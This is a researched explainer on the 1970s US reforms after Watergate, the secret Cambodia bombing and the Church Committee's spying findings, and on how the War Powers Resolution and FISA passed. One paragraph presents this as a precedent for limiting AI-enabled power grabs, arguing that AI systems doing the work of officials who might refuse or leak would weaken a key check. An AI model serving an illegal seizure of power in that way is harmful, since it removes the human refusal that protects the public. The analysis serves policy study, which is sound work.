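# The Watergate-era reforms as a precedent for limiting executive power after a scandal, and for laws against AI-enabled power grabs

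## What were the Watergate-era reforms, and what were they a response to?

The Watergate-era reforms are federal laws that the US Congress passed between 1973 and 1978 to limit what presidents, and the agencies under them, can do in secret or on their own authority. They are named after the Watergate scandal, which began with a burglary in June 1972 and ended with President Richard Nixon's resignation in August 1974. Some of the best-known laws responded instead to two other problems that came to light in the same few years. Presidents had widened a war in Indochina without asking Congress, and the government had secretly spied on Americans for decades. Senator Jacob Javits introduced the first war powers bill in June 1970, two years before the burglary, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *War Powers* (1973).

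### War, burglary and spying

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. Congress never declared war in Vietnam, but in 1964 it passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which broadly approved military force. Presidents Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon both continued the fighting after it passed. Johnson told a press conference that he had not thought even that resolution necessary.

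In neighboring Cambodia the government went further and hid what it was doing. Cambodia was officially neutral, but North Vietnamese troops kept bases there, and in March 1969 Nixon authorized bombing them in secret. Over the next fourteen months B-52 bombers flew 3,875 missions. *The Shadow War in Cambodia* (2017), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how the missions were hidden. Crews took off for targets in South Vietnam, and radar controllers on the ground redirected them across the border in flight. Afterwards, Major Hal Knight, who supervised the radar crews at one base, burned every paper that showed the real coordinates, and the official report gave the false ones. The North Vietnamese obviously knew where the bombs were landing, but Congress knew nothing, apart from a handful of leaders briefed by Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger.

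In March 1973, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon for records of air operations in Cambodia. The Pentagon's reply left out every B-52 strike before May 1970. Knight had left the Air Force by then and had written to a senator, and the story came out in hearings that July. Melvin Laird, the former defense secretary, insisted for three weeks that he had never ordered anyone to falsify documents. The committee then released a 1969 memorandum that, Time reported, showed he had approved the false reporting.

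The Watergate affair unfolded at the same time. On June 17, 1972, police arrested five men inside the headquarters of the Democratic National Committee, in Washington's Watergate complex, with surveillance equipment and more than $3,500 in cash. The Watergate Special Prosecution Force later wrote in its report that the burglars were agents of Nixon's re-election committee. The White House denied any connection, and Nixon won a landslide that November.

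In February 1973 the Senate voted unanimously to create an investigating committee under Sam Ervin, a North Carolina Democrat. The U.S. Senate's *Select Committee on Presidential Campaign Activities*, an official history of the inquiry, credits part of the committee's success to cooperative witnesses. The two most important were John Dean, a former White House counsel, who testified that the president had approved the cover-up, and Alexander Butterfield, another former aide, who revealed that Nixon taped conversations in the White House. The tapes then became the focus of the dispute. The committee subpoenaed them and sued when Nixon refused to comply, but a federal court dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction.

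In May 1973, the attorney general appointed Archibald Cox, an outside lawyer, as special prosecutor to run the criminal investigation. In October, an appeals court ordered Nixon to give Cox the recordings. Nixon decided to offer written summaries instead. A single senator, the 72-year-old John Stennis, would check them against nine tapes with the help of one White House lawyer, according to the law review article *An Original Model of the Independent Counsel Statute*. Cox rejected this plan.

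On Saturday, October 20, 1973, Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to fire Cox. Richardson refused and resigned, as did his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, though some accounts say Nixon fired Ruckelshaus before he could resign. Solicitor General Robert Bork, the department's third-ranking official, then carried out the order. *Watergate special prosecutor dismissed in so-called "Saturday Night Massacre"* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2009) gives this sequence of events, which is still known by that nickname. The next day, the Department of Justice (1973) abolished Cox's office.

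The firing of Cox backfired, and the House began the impeachment process ten days later. The National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records* shows that the Justice Department had re-established the special prosecutor's office by November 2. Leon Jaworski became the new prosecutor, and on November 14 a federal judge ruled that firing Cox had been illegal. Jaworski's demand for the tapes reached the Supreme Court, which ruled unanimously on July 24, 1974 that Nixon must surrender them. The recordings proved that Nixon had helped plan the cover-up. The House Judiciary Committee adopted three articles of impeachment, and Nixon resigned on August 9, before the full House could vote.

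The spying took longest to come out. Berger and Tausanovitch (2018) recount in *Lessons From Watergate* that the Watergate investigators found Nixon trying to use private tax files against his opponents. Some of the spying was also linked to the secret war. After a newspaper story about the Cambodian bombing in 1969, the FBI tapped the telephones of 17 people in a failed search for the source. But the FBI had been carrying out illegal surveillance since long before Nixon became president. In January 1975 the Senate set up a second investigating committee, under Frank Church of Idaho, to look into the intelligence agencies themselves.

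### How Congress makes a law, and how it takes a power back

A bill must pass the House and the Senate in identical form before it goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it or veto it by sending it back with objections. If the president does nothing, the bill becomes law as long as Congress is in session. If Congress has adjourned for good, the bill dies, which is called a "pocket veto".

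Congress can pass a bill over a regular veto, but this override takes two thirds of the members voting in each chamber. The chamber where the bill began votes first, and if the override fails there, the other chamber does not vote, as the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Override Procedure in the House and Senate* (2026) explains. A president can therefore block a bill with the support of slightly more than a third of the members voting in one chamber.

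Presidents' vetoes nearly always stand. Up to 2019, Congress had overridden 111 of 2,576 vetoes, or about 4 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regular Vetoes and Pocket Vetoes*. (The total includes pocket vetoes, which Congress has no chance to override.) In January 2026, the House failed to override President Donald Trump's vetoes of two bills, even though more than 20 Republicans joined the Democrats on each vote, according to Fox News' *Trump calls for massive defense budget, addresses Greenland acquisition and Venezuela*.

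Congress also passes resolutions. Unless it proposes a constitutional amendment, a joint resolution becomes law the same way a bill does, and the president can veto it. A concurrent resolution also needs both chambers, but it never goes to the president and has no legal force by itself. Congress uses concurrent resolutions for routine purposes such as adjourning or stating an opinion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bills, Resolutions, Nominations, and Treaties* (2025). The War Powers Resolution of 1973 is a joint resolution, so it is a statute despite its title.

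In 1969 the Senate voted 70 to 16 for the National Commitments Resolution, a nonbinding statement that the United States could commit itself to a foreign power only through action by both Congress and the executive. The next year, Nixon sent troops into Cambodia without the consent of Congress. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee complained that the executive had ignored the resolution, and it concluded that only a binding law would be enough.

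When a binding law gives the president a power, such as the power to declare emergencies, Congress can find it hard to take back. It has to pass a new law, which the president can veto, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Congress used the legislative veto to avoid this problem. This was a clause in the original law that let one or both chambers, or sometimes a single committee, cancel a particular executive action by majority vote and without the president's signature. The first such clause dates from 1932, when President Herbert Hoover offered it in exchange for authority to reorganize the government. By the early 1980s Congress had put one in hundreds of statutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026). The U.S. Congress' *War Powers Resolution* (1973) includes one that requires the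 president to withdraw forces from unauthorized hostilities if Congress directs it by concurrent resolution.

In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha*. Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge had suspended his deportation. The House, voting alone under a legislative veto clause, reversed the suspension. The Court's majority reasoned that this vote was legislation because it changed the legal rights of a person outside Congress, and that legislation must pass both chambers and go to the president. Two weeks later the Court also rejected a veto that required both chambers to agree, which put the veto clause in the War Powers Resolution in serious doubt.

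Courts have generally struck only the legislative veto clause from these statutes and left the rest in force, so the executive keeps the power Congress delegated, while Congress loses an easy way to take it back. Justice William Rehnquist objected in dissent that Congress would not have wanted to grant the power in Chadha's case without the veto. That seems true of many of these statutes, since Congress often got the veto in return for granting the power.

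The executive branch also has to decide what a law means before a court rules on it, if one ever does. That job falls largely to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small office in the Justice Department. According to the Department of Justice's *Office of Legal Counsel*, its lawyers advise the president and the agencies, settle legal disputes between agencies, and review every executive order before the president issues it. The Department of Justice's *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* describes the office's advice to executive officials as "controlling", meaning that they are to follow it. The same guidance calls for OLC lawyers to be candid and independent even when policymakers want a different answer.

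Lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) work for the branch whose limits they interpret, and the statutes often give them leeway. For example, the time limit in the War Powers Resolution applies when American forces enter "hostilities", but the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) notes that the statute does not define the word. If the OLC concludes that an operation falls short of hostilities, officials can continue it as though there were no deadline until Congress or a judge stops them.

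### The laws themselves

Berger and Tausanovitch describe fifteen statutes from 1972 to 1978, including limits on campaign contributions, a stronger Freedom of Information Act and a ban on bribing foreign officials. Their survey, written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress as a guide to what Congress might do after Trump, traces almost all of the reforms to Nixon's misconduct. This overstates his role in the war powers and surveillance laws, which were also a response to the conduct of earlier presidents, but the survey gives a good idea of how broad the effort was. The table lists seven of the statutes, plus the Church Committee.

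| Year | Reform | Abuse it answered | Device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | War Powers Resolution | Undeclared war in Vietnam and concealed bombing of Cambodia | Deadline: the president must report to Congress within 48 hours and end the fighting within 60 days (90 at most) unless Congress authorizes it |
| 1974 | Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act | Nixon's refusal to spend tens of billions of dollars that Congress had provided | Spending rule: the president may withhold money only in limited circumstances |
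| 1974 | Privacy Act | Government misuse of personal information | Disclosure rules: agencies need a person's written consent to release records, with exceptions, and people can see and correct their own files |
| 1975–76 | Church Committee, and the permanent intelligence committees that followed | Secret spying on Americans by the FBI and the CIA | Watchdog inside Congress |
| 1976 | National Emergencies Act | Old states of emergency that no president had ended | Deadline: an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it |
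| 1978 | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | Wiretapping of Americans in the name of national security | Court approval: a special court reviews applications for surveillance |
| 1978 | Inspector General Act | Fraud and abuse inside agencies, and the distrust that Watergate left | Watchdog inside the agency: inspectors general, at first in 12 agencies, who report to Congress as well as to the agency's head |
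| 1978 | Ethics in Government Act | The firing of Cox, and officials' conflicts of interest | Disclosure of officials' finances, and a special prosecutor whom judges appoint |

All of these devices depend on people to carry them out. A deadline matters only if someone in Congress is willing to act when it passes, a surveillance court can rule only on the applications that officials bring to it, and an inspector general is a check only while still in the job. The legislators of the 1970s were also counting on impeachment as a backstop. Elizabeth Holtzman, who voted for the articles of impeachment against Nixon as a young member of the House, later told Bendavid in *Trump attacks Watergate laws in massive shift of ethics system* that it was naive to think Nixon's example would deter later presidents.

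Experts disagree about whether the reforms have had lasting success. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who once ran the OLC, told Harvard Law Today in 2022 that they had on the whole been "remarkably successful" for almost five decades, though he counted the War Powers Resolution among the failures. John Yoo, another former Justice Department official, told Bendavid that several of the laws went too far and that the presidency had worked better before them. Goldsmith spoke before Trump's second term began. The historian Bruce Schulman described the opening weeks of that term as "a frontal attack" on what remained of the post-Nixon order, in an interview with Keith (2025) in *After Watergate, Congress curbed the presidency. Now, Trump is testing those limits*.

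Much of the disagreement is about how easily a president can escape a legal limit. The president's lawyers can read the law narrowly. Officials can act in secret, as they did in bombing Cambodia. The president can remove whoever enforces the rule, as Nixon removed Cox. Sometimes the executive gets Congress to change the law.

This history is useful to people who worry about an AI-enabled power grab, in which an official, a leader or a small group uses AI to take or keep power outside lawful limits. Illegal government projects have usually needed many people's cooperation, and some of those people refuse or talk. Two men refused to fire Cox before Nixon found a third who would, and the secret bombing relied on a radar officer who later wrote to a senator. If AI systems could do the work of such people, fewer humans would be able to refuse, and more would depend on written law and on whoever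 can enforce it. Gene Healy of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Keith that the post-Watergate years saw the last serious and sustained effort by Congress to put the presidency back within its constitutional limits. Anyone drafting limits on how a government may use AI would want to know which of the laws from that period continued to constrain presidents, and how presidents avoided the others.

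## What did the Church Committee find, and what came of it?

Until 1975 Congress hardly supervised the intelligence agencies. In the Senate the job belonged to two small subcommittees, which met rarely and kept no records, and usually only the chairman and the CIA director attended. In 1953 Mike Mansfield of Montana proposed a joint House-Senate committee to oversee the CIA. The Senate rejected the proposal by 59 to 27 in 1956, and ten of its co-sponsors voted against it, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *The Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2026). Many senators did not want to know about the CIA's work. Leverett Saltonstall, a Republican who had helped to set up the old system, said that CIA officials were willing to talk and that it was the senators who were reluctant, according to Just Security's *A Mid-Life Crisis for Senate Intelligence?* (2026).

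By the end of 1974 Mansfield was majority leader and Nixon had resigned. On December 22 Seymour Hersh reported on the front page of the New York Times that the CIA had spied for years on antiwar activists inside the United States, which its charter forbade. President Gerald Ford asked his vice president, Nelson Rockefeller, to lead a commission on the charges. On January 27, 1975 the Senate voted 82 to 4 to open its own investigation, and the House opened another.

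### How the committee worked

The Senate committee had six Democrats and five Republicans. Mansfield first offered the chair to Philip Hart of Michigan, who declined because of his health, and then gave it to Frank Church, who had lobbied for it (U.S. Senate Historical Office, *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*). Because this was a temporary select committee, party leaders could pick its members without regard to seniority (Langston 2015, *Rediscovering Congressional Intelligence Oversight*), and they chose people who disagreed with one another. Walter Mondale, a liberal Democrat, led the work on domestic spying. Barry Goldwater, a conservative Republican, wrote to a colleague during the inquiry that the less senators knew about the CIA, the better off the country was.

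The committee's main difficulty was getting documents. At a White House meeting early in the inquiry, Kissinger wanted to limit what the committee could see, and William Colby, the CIA director, suggested making Church sign a secrecy agreement. The CIA eventually opened its top secret files in return for the right to read the committee's draft report before publication, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified records. According to Langston, the White House cooperated partly because Ford's aides feared a second Watergate committee and a court ruling on how far Congress's subpoena power reached.

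The staff, 150 people at its peak, used an internal CIA report on the agency's own misdeeds, nicknamed the "Family Jewels", to decide what else to ask for. They had planned to study only the CIA. According to *Time of Investigations Part 1*, a history of the National Security Agency's part in the affair, they then found references during a document search to SHAMROCK, a program at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) says the most important lesson of the inquiry was that overseers need regular access to an agency's working papers, because its leaders' briefings do not adequately describe what it does.

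Over 16 months the committee questioned about 800 witnesses, some 250 of them under oath in closed session and 50 in public, and obtained about 110,000 pages of documents. It did most of its work in private, but at the first televised hearing Church held up a CIA pistol that fired poison darts (*Church Committee Created*). The committee issued 14 reports. All of them had support from both parties, according to the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021).

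### What the agencies had done

FBI headquarters alone held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, 65,000 of which it opened in 1972. At one point the bureau kept a list of at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency. The table gives the committee's figures for the other large programs.

| Program | Years | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| CIA mail opening | 1953–1973 | Nearly 250,000 letters, and an index of nearly 1.5 million names |
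| FBI mail opening | 1940–1966 | At least 130,000 letters, in eight cities |
| CIA Operation CHAOS, on domestic dissent | 1967–1973 | 300,000 people in a computer index, with separate files on about 7,200 Americans and over 100 groups |
| NSA SHAMROCK, on international telegrams | 1945–1975 | Millions of telegrams; in later years analysts reviewed about 150,000 a month |
| NSA MINARET, on people named in watch lists | 1969–1973 | About 2,000 reports to other agencies |
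| Army intelligence files on civilians | Mid-1960s–1971 | An estimated 100,000 Americans |
| Tax agency intelligence files | 1969–1973 | More than 11,000 people and groups |

The officials who ran the mail program knew that it was illegal. In 1970 the heads of the FBI and the CIA signed a document telling Nixon that opening mail was against the law, falsely claiming that it had stopped, and recommending that it resume. Nixon approved the proposal but withdrew his approval five days later, and the CIA kept opening letters anyway. The Church Committee found that CIA officials were worried about the "flap potential" if the public heard about the program. They had even intercepted a letter to Nixon when he was running for president in 1968.

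SHAMROCK began in August 1945, seven years before the NSA existed, when Army officers asked three telegraph companies for copies of foreign governments' messages. The companies' lawyers said this would be illegal in peacetime, but the companies agreed on condition that the attorney general would protect them from lawsuits, according to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). Officials repeated the assurances in 1947 and 1949 but warned that they could not bind a later administration. As far as the committee could tell, the companies never asked again, though they kept handing over telegrams for another 26 years. By then the NSA had access to virtually all the international telegrams Americans sent through two of the three companies. Church said the program appeared to violate both the Communications Act of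 1934 and the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, as PBS reports.

The NSA also searched the telegrams using watch lists. Other agencies supplied names, and NSA analysts picked out messages to, from or about those people. At first the lists mostly concerned travel to Cuba and threats to the president. From 1967 they also included antiwar and civil rights activists, because officials suspected that foreign governments were behind the protests. The NSA found no significant foreign support or control of the protests. In 1969 it named the program MINARET and told its staff to keep the agency's name off the reports. The program ended in the autumn of 1973, after Attorney General Elliot Richardson advised the NSA that the lists were of "questionable legality".

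Church's best-known statement concerns this agency. On NBC's *Meet the Press* on August 17, 1975, while his staff were investigating the NSA and before the public had heard much about it, he described the government's ability to monitor messages sent through the air. He did not name the NSA, and he called the capability necessary for watching enemies abroad. But he said it could be turned on Americans at any time, and then "there would be no place to hide". If a dictator ever took charge, he warned, people could not organize resistance, however privately, without the government knowing. He presented this as a danger and did not accuse the NSA of having brought it about. He wanted the agency to work within the law and under proper supervision. Such law was lacking in 1975. The NSA's general counsel told the committee that no statute limited its interception of signals, and that the Fourth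 Amendment did not apply when it picked up Americans' international messages for foreign intelligence.

The FBI also tried to disrupt groups and "neutralize" people it considered a threat, under a program called COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program". Agents wrote anonymously to employers to get people fired and to spouses to break up marriages. One field office reported that its letter accusing an activist of infidelity had "contributed very strongly" to the end of her marriage. Some of the tactics could have got people killed. Agents falsely labeled members of violent groups as government informants. They also sent a Chicago gang leader an anonymous letter claiming that the Black Panthers planned to murder him, hoping he would retaliate.

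The FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King Jr. ran from late 1963 until his death in 1968. After King's "I have a dream" speech, the bureau's Domestic Intelligence Division called him the "most dangerous and effective Negro leader in the country", and officials soon discussed choosing a replacement for him. The FBI bugged his hotel rooms and mailed him a recording with a note that King and his advisers read as a threat to release the tape unless he killed himself. In early 1968, headquarters was still justifying the campaign by saying that King might one day give up nonviolence. William Sullivan ran the campaign and headed the FBI's intelligence division for ten years. He testified that he had never heard anyone there ask whether what they were doing was lawful.

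The FBI's domestic intelligence investigations led to few convictions. Between 1960 and 1974 the bureau carried out more than 500,000 investigations of supposed subversives, yet the government had prosecuted nobody since 1957 under the laws against planning or advocating its overthrow. Congress's auditors estimated that only 1.3 percent of the FBI's 17,528 domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974 led to a conviction. The FBI replied that the figure was unfair because it left out investigations of groups. The committee credited the bureau with real successes, such as informants who revealed plans to ambush police officers and to dynamite two city blocks, but objected to the much larger effort devoted to investigating people's opinions.

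The finding that most shaped the reforms was that political surveillance had gone on under every president from Franklin Roosevelt to Nixon. Roosevelt had the FBI file the names of people who sent telegrams against his defense policy. Harry Truman received inside information on unions' negotiating plans, and Dwight Eisenhower received reports on Eleanor Roosevelt's social contacts with foreign officials. The Kennedy administration had the FBI tap a congressional aide and a Washington law firm. Johnson asked for checks on the staff of his 1964 opponent, Barry Goldwater. Nixon's wiretaps brought him political gossip, including some about a Supreme Court justice. A Democratic chairman published the list, although four of the six presidents were Democrats.

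Because six administrations had done the same thing, the inquiry was hard to dismiss as an attack on Nixon's party, and it seemed that electing a better president would not stop the abuses. The committee blamed vague instructions from above, a Congress that seldom asked questions, and the tendency of programs to grow. Tom Charles Huston, a Nixon aide who in 1970 had drawn up a plan for more illegal spying, testified that agents who begin by watching young bombers can go on to watch peaceful picketers, and end up watching anyone whose car has a rival candidate's sticker on it.

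### The fight over publication

The committee also investigated plots to kill foreign leaders. In a passage that Good Authority reprints, it reported evidence of at least eight CIA plots against Fidel Castro of Cuba between 1960 and 1965, including schemes with poison cigars and exploding seashells. American officials had also plotted to kill Patrice Lumumba of Congo, but his Congolese enemies killed him first. According to the Church Committee's *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975), no foreign leader died because of a plot that Americans had started, but Americans had encouraged or known about the coup plots that led to the deaths of Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic, Ngo Dinh Diem in South Vietnam and General René Schneider in Chile. Two Democratic and two Republican presidents were in office during these operations, according to the New York Review of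 Books. The committee could not determine whether any of them had ordered a killing. Officials had practiced "plausible denial", which meant talking so vaguely that nobody could trace an order to the president.

Ford tried to stop the report. Colby told him that publishing it would do "grievous damage", and Ford ticked the option of no report on a memo from his staff. He wrote to Church asking him not to publish. Church answered on November 4, 1975 that people must learn of their government's mistakes to correct them. The committee removed the names of some CIA officers and published the report on November 20.

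The House committee, under Otis Pike of New York, asked less than Church's about civil liberties and more about what intelligence cost and whether it worked. It also fought the White House openly over classified papers. In January 1976 the House voted 246 to 124 to withhold the committee's report until the president had cleared it. A copy leaked to the television reporter Daniel Schorr, who passed it to the Village Voice, and the text is now available as the House Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Unexpurgated Pike Report* (1976). But the leaked report gave the House little basis for legislation. Church had let the CIA read his drafts, which made his committee somewhat less independent but also made it difficult to call his record reckless when he overruled the president.

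Critics called the committee reckless anyway. In December 1975 gunmen killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, outside his home. The evidence does not link his death to the committee, which had never received the names of officers like him, as George H. W. Bush, the next CIA director, confirmed. An anti-CIA magazine called *CounterSpy* had already printed Welch's name. Defenders of the CIA still used the murder to argue that the investigations were putting officers' lives at risk. The murder also drew public attention away from the abuses, as the U.S. Senate Historical Office notes. In 1980, when Church lost his seat, his fellow Idaho senator James McClure was still accusing him of having betrayed CIA agents.

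A broader complaint, revived after the attacks of September 11, 2001, is that the inquiry left the CIA too timid to recruit good spies. This is hard to test, because nobody can count the agents the CIA did not recruit. The laws that followed dealt with surveillance inside the United States and reporting to Congress. They did not stop anyone from recruiting foreigners abroad, so any damage must have come through caution and low morale. On the other side, the committee noted a view that the FBI had let its work against foreign spies suffer because it spent so much time on American protesters. Colby, who had fought the assassination report, also testified in early 1976 that a permanent oversight committee would help give the country the best intelligence in the world.

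Others questioned Church's motives because he announced a run for president in March 1976, before the final report was out. Some critics thought he had been too gentle. The journalist Carl Bernstein wrote in 1977 that the committee had covered up how closely the CIA worked with the American press.

### What came of it

In its final report of April 1976, the committee made 96 recommendations. It mainly argued that intelligence agencies needed basic laws setting out what they could and could not do. The FBI's domestic intelligence work and the NSA had no such law, and the committee found the CIA's vague and incomplete. John Tower of Texas, the Republican vice chairman, agreed that there had been excesses but warned in a separate statement against restraining the president unnecessarily.

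The first result was a permanent Senate committee on intelligence, which senior senators nearly blocked. In April 1976 the Rules Committee voted 5 to 4 to replace the plan with another temporary study. Mansfield had a small group write a compromise, which the Senate passed on May 19, more than twenty years after his first attempt. The new Select Committee on Intelligence had 15 members, limited to eight years of service so that they would not become apologists for the agencies. It had sole authority over the CIA but shared authority over the FBI and military intelligence with older committees. The House set up its own committee in 1977.

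The U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 107th Congress* lists the resolution that created the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence among the chamber's "non-statutory" orders, so it didn't need a president's signature and a president can't repeal it. In 1977 and 1978, the committee reviewed and voted on every covert action, which in several cases led the executive to change or end the operation, according to the committee's *Report to the Senate* (1979).

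The Senate Intelligence Committee's later record is mixed. It has passed an annual intelligence bill in all but five of its fifty years, which Just Security considers a sign of unusual cooperation between the parties. But it has to share oversight of the military programs that take most of the intelligence budget, and according to the article, this divided responsibility has led to gaps in oversight. In 2009 the committee began investigating the CIA's secret detention and interrogation program, and its Republican members withdrew from the investigation. In 2014 the CIA admitted that it had improperly entered the committee's computer network, as Langston recounts.

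Much of the remaining reform came from the executive branch. On February 18, 1976, before the committee had finished, Ford signed Executive Order 11905, which set rules for the intelligence agencies and forbade government employees to take part in "political assassination". Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines for the FBI the same year. They required agents to have evidence pointing toward violence and crime, not just opinions, before opening a full domestic security investigation. These measures took effect quickly and addressed much of the criticism, but later officials could drop them. Church objected at the time that any president could undo the assassination ban with another order.

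| Result | Form | Who can change it | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate and House intelligence committees, 1976–77 | Resolution of each chamber | That chamber alone | Both still exist |
| Assassination ban, 1976 | Executive order | Any president | Later presidents reissued it |
| Levi guidelines, 1976 | Attorney general's guidelines | Any attorney general | Successors loosened them in 1983, 2002 and 2008 |
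| Rules for all intelligence agencies, 1978 | Executive order | Any president | Ronald Reagan revoked the order in 1981 |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, 1978 | Statute | Congress, by a new law | Congress has amended it heavily |
| Charter for the intelligence agencies, 1978 | Bill | – | Congress never passed it |

The assassination ban formally remains in force, but no president has defined "assassination." Peter Kornbluh of the National Security Archive credits Church's decision to publish with ending officially sanctioned murder of foreign leaders for nearly half a century. That seems right about covert plots such as those involving poison cigars, but the government has continued to kill people it classes as military targets, including the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020. In November 2025 the archive reported that the Trump administration was openly threatening to kill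 Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. According to press reports, government lawyers were preparing to argue that he was a "narco-terrorist" and so a legitimate target.

The largest failure was the charter, a single law that would have set the duties and limits of every intelligence agency. In May 1977 President Jimmy Carter and Mondale, by then his vice president, met the new Senate committee and agreed to write it. Carter would also issue an executive order to apply until the law passed. He signed Executive Order 12036 in January 1978, and the bill, S. 2525, followed in February. The bill was long and complicated, and everyone involved thought it could pass only if the committee and the executive agreed on it. The committee expected a full Senate vote in 1979.

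That vote never took place. In late 1979 Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and after that few politicians wanted to restrict the CIA. In 1980 Congress passed one piece of the charter, a requirement that the agencies keep both intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". The next year Reagan replaced Carter's stopgap with Executive Order 12333, which remained the basic rulebook for American intelligence for decades.

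## Why could Congress pass these laws in the 1970s?

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and a proposed charter for the intelligence agencies came before the same Congress, and President Carter supported both. FISA was introduced nine months earlier and passed in October 1978, before the crises that ended the charter's chances of passing.

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a general explanation of such timing in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He argued that specialists draft and revise proposals for years, whether or not anyone in power is interested. Meanwhile, officials change their minds about which problems are urgent, and the public mood and the balance of seats shift. A political window opens when a proposal, an urgent problem and favorable politics briefly coincide, often after a crisis or an election, and someone has to push the proposal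 through before attention moves on. The theory is easy to fit to any law after the fact, since every law that passes had a problem, a draft and enough votes. But it also suggests that the draft usually exists before the crisis, which can be tested by checking when each law was first drafted.

| Date | Event | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | House passes its first war powers resolution | 289–39 |
| April 1972 | Senate passes a stricter war powers bill | 68–16 |
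| June 17, 1972 | Watergate burglary | – |
| June 19, 1972 | Supreme Court limits warrantless wiretaps in the *Keith* case | 8–0 |
| October 10 and 12, 1973 | Senate, then House, approve the final War Powers Resolution | 75–20 and 238–123 |
| October 20, 1973 | Saturday Night Massacre | – |
| October 24, 1973 | Nixon vetoes the War Powers Resolution | – |
| November 7, 1973 | House, then Senate, override the veto | 284–135 and 75–18 |
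| November 1974 | Democrats gain 49 House seats | – |
| October 1976 | Law creates an inspector general for the health and welfare department | – |
| April 18, 1978 | House passes the Inspector General Act | No count in the official history |
| April 20, 1978 | Senate passes FISA | 95–1 |
| September 7, 1978 | House passes its version of FISA | 246–128 |
| September 22 and 27, 1978 | Senate amends the Inspector General Act, and the House accepts the changes | No count in the official history |
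| October 12, 1978 | House approves the final FISA, and Carter signs the Inspector General Act | 226–176 on FISA |
| October 25, 1978 | Carter signs FISA | – |

The official history printed with the U.S. Congress' *Inspector General Act of 1978* (1978) gives only the dates when each chamber acted. The House took five days to accept the Senate's amendments, so the two chambers probably had few remaining disagreements.

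### How the War Powers Resolution got its two thirds

The House and Senate began with different ideas of what a war powers law should do. Fisher (2008), in *Thomas F. Eagleton*, traces the bills from 1970 on. Under the first House version, the president was to consult Congress "whenever feasible" and report after sending troops. By 1973, the House bill also required the president to stop fighting after 120 days unless Congress approved, and it let Congress order an earlier withdrawal by concurrent resolution. But it still did not define when a president could start fighting.

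The Senate's bill, which Jacob Javits and the Missouri Democrat Thomas Eagleton championed, would have let a president use force without Congress's prior approval only to respond to attacks on the United States or its forces abroad, or direct and imminent threats of such attacks, and to rescue endangered Americans. Even in these emergencies, the fighting would have had to stop after 30 days unless Congress approved more.

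A conference committee of members from both chambers wrote the final text. The committee set the deadline at 60 days, plus 30 more if the president certified that withdrawing the troops safely required it. It kept a shorter version of the Senate's list but put it in an opening section titled "Purpose and Policy". According to the House's *Deschler's Precedents*, the committee's report explained that the later sections did not depend on that list. A president who went to war for some other reason would therefore face the same reporting duty and deadline as one responding to an attack.

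This vagueness helped the bill pass, because senators who had spent three years demanding prior permission could cite the list, while House members who disliked strict limits could ignore it. Members argued in the final debates about whether the list limited the president at all.

Eagleton thought his colleagues had given up the bill's main purpose. He told the Senate that "the child has been kidnapped" and that the new text let any president fight anywhere, for any reason, for up to 90 days. He had already failed to close one large gap. His main amendment that July, according to the Congressional Record (1973), concerned the CIA and paramilitary forces, but the final law covers only the armed forces.

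Some conservatives in Congress read the text the same way. Barry Goldwater said he could almost vote for the bill because it gave the president broader powers than those it was meant to correct, but he opposed it because of the deadline. James Grover, a New York Republican, called it "a permanent Gulf of Tonkin resolution" in the House debate reproduced in Teaching American History's *Debate to Override President Richard Nixon’s Veto of the War Powers Resolution* (1973).

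Javits answered that presidents already claimed they could fight for as long as they liked, so any deadline would restrict them. He cited Nixon's veto message as the best evidence that the bill would have an effect. Javits seems to have been right on the narrow legal point, because the resolution disclaims any change to either branch's constitutional powers and so cannot have given the president a new one. Eagleton's argument was more practical: troops tend to stay once they are in combat, and a president who sent them could now claim that Congress had approved in advance.

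In October 1973 the House approved the War Powers Resolution by 238 to 123, three votes short of the two thirds needed to override a veto. Congress had not overridden any of Nixon's vetoes that year, and Senator Thomas Eagleton counted eight failed attempts in a row. In June the House had failed to override Nixon's veto of a bill to end the bombing of Cambodia immediately, and Congress settled for a cutoff in August.

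Nixon had Cox fired on October 20, more than a week after both chambers had approved the final text of the War Powers Resolution. The firing therefore can't have moved Congress to pass the resolution, contrary to what Stebenne writes in *Why the War Powers Resolution Has Disappointed Its Supporters*. Nixon vetoed the resolution on October 24, and the firing probably did help with the override, which succeeded in the House with four votes to spare.

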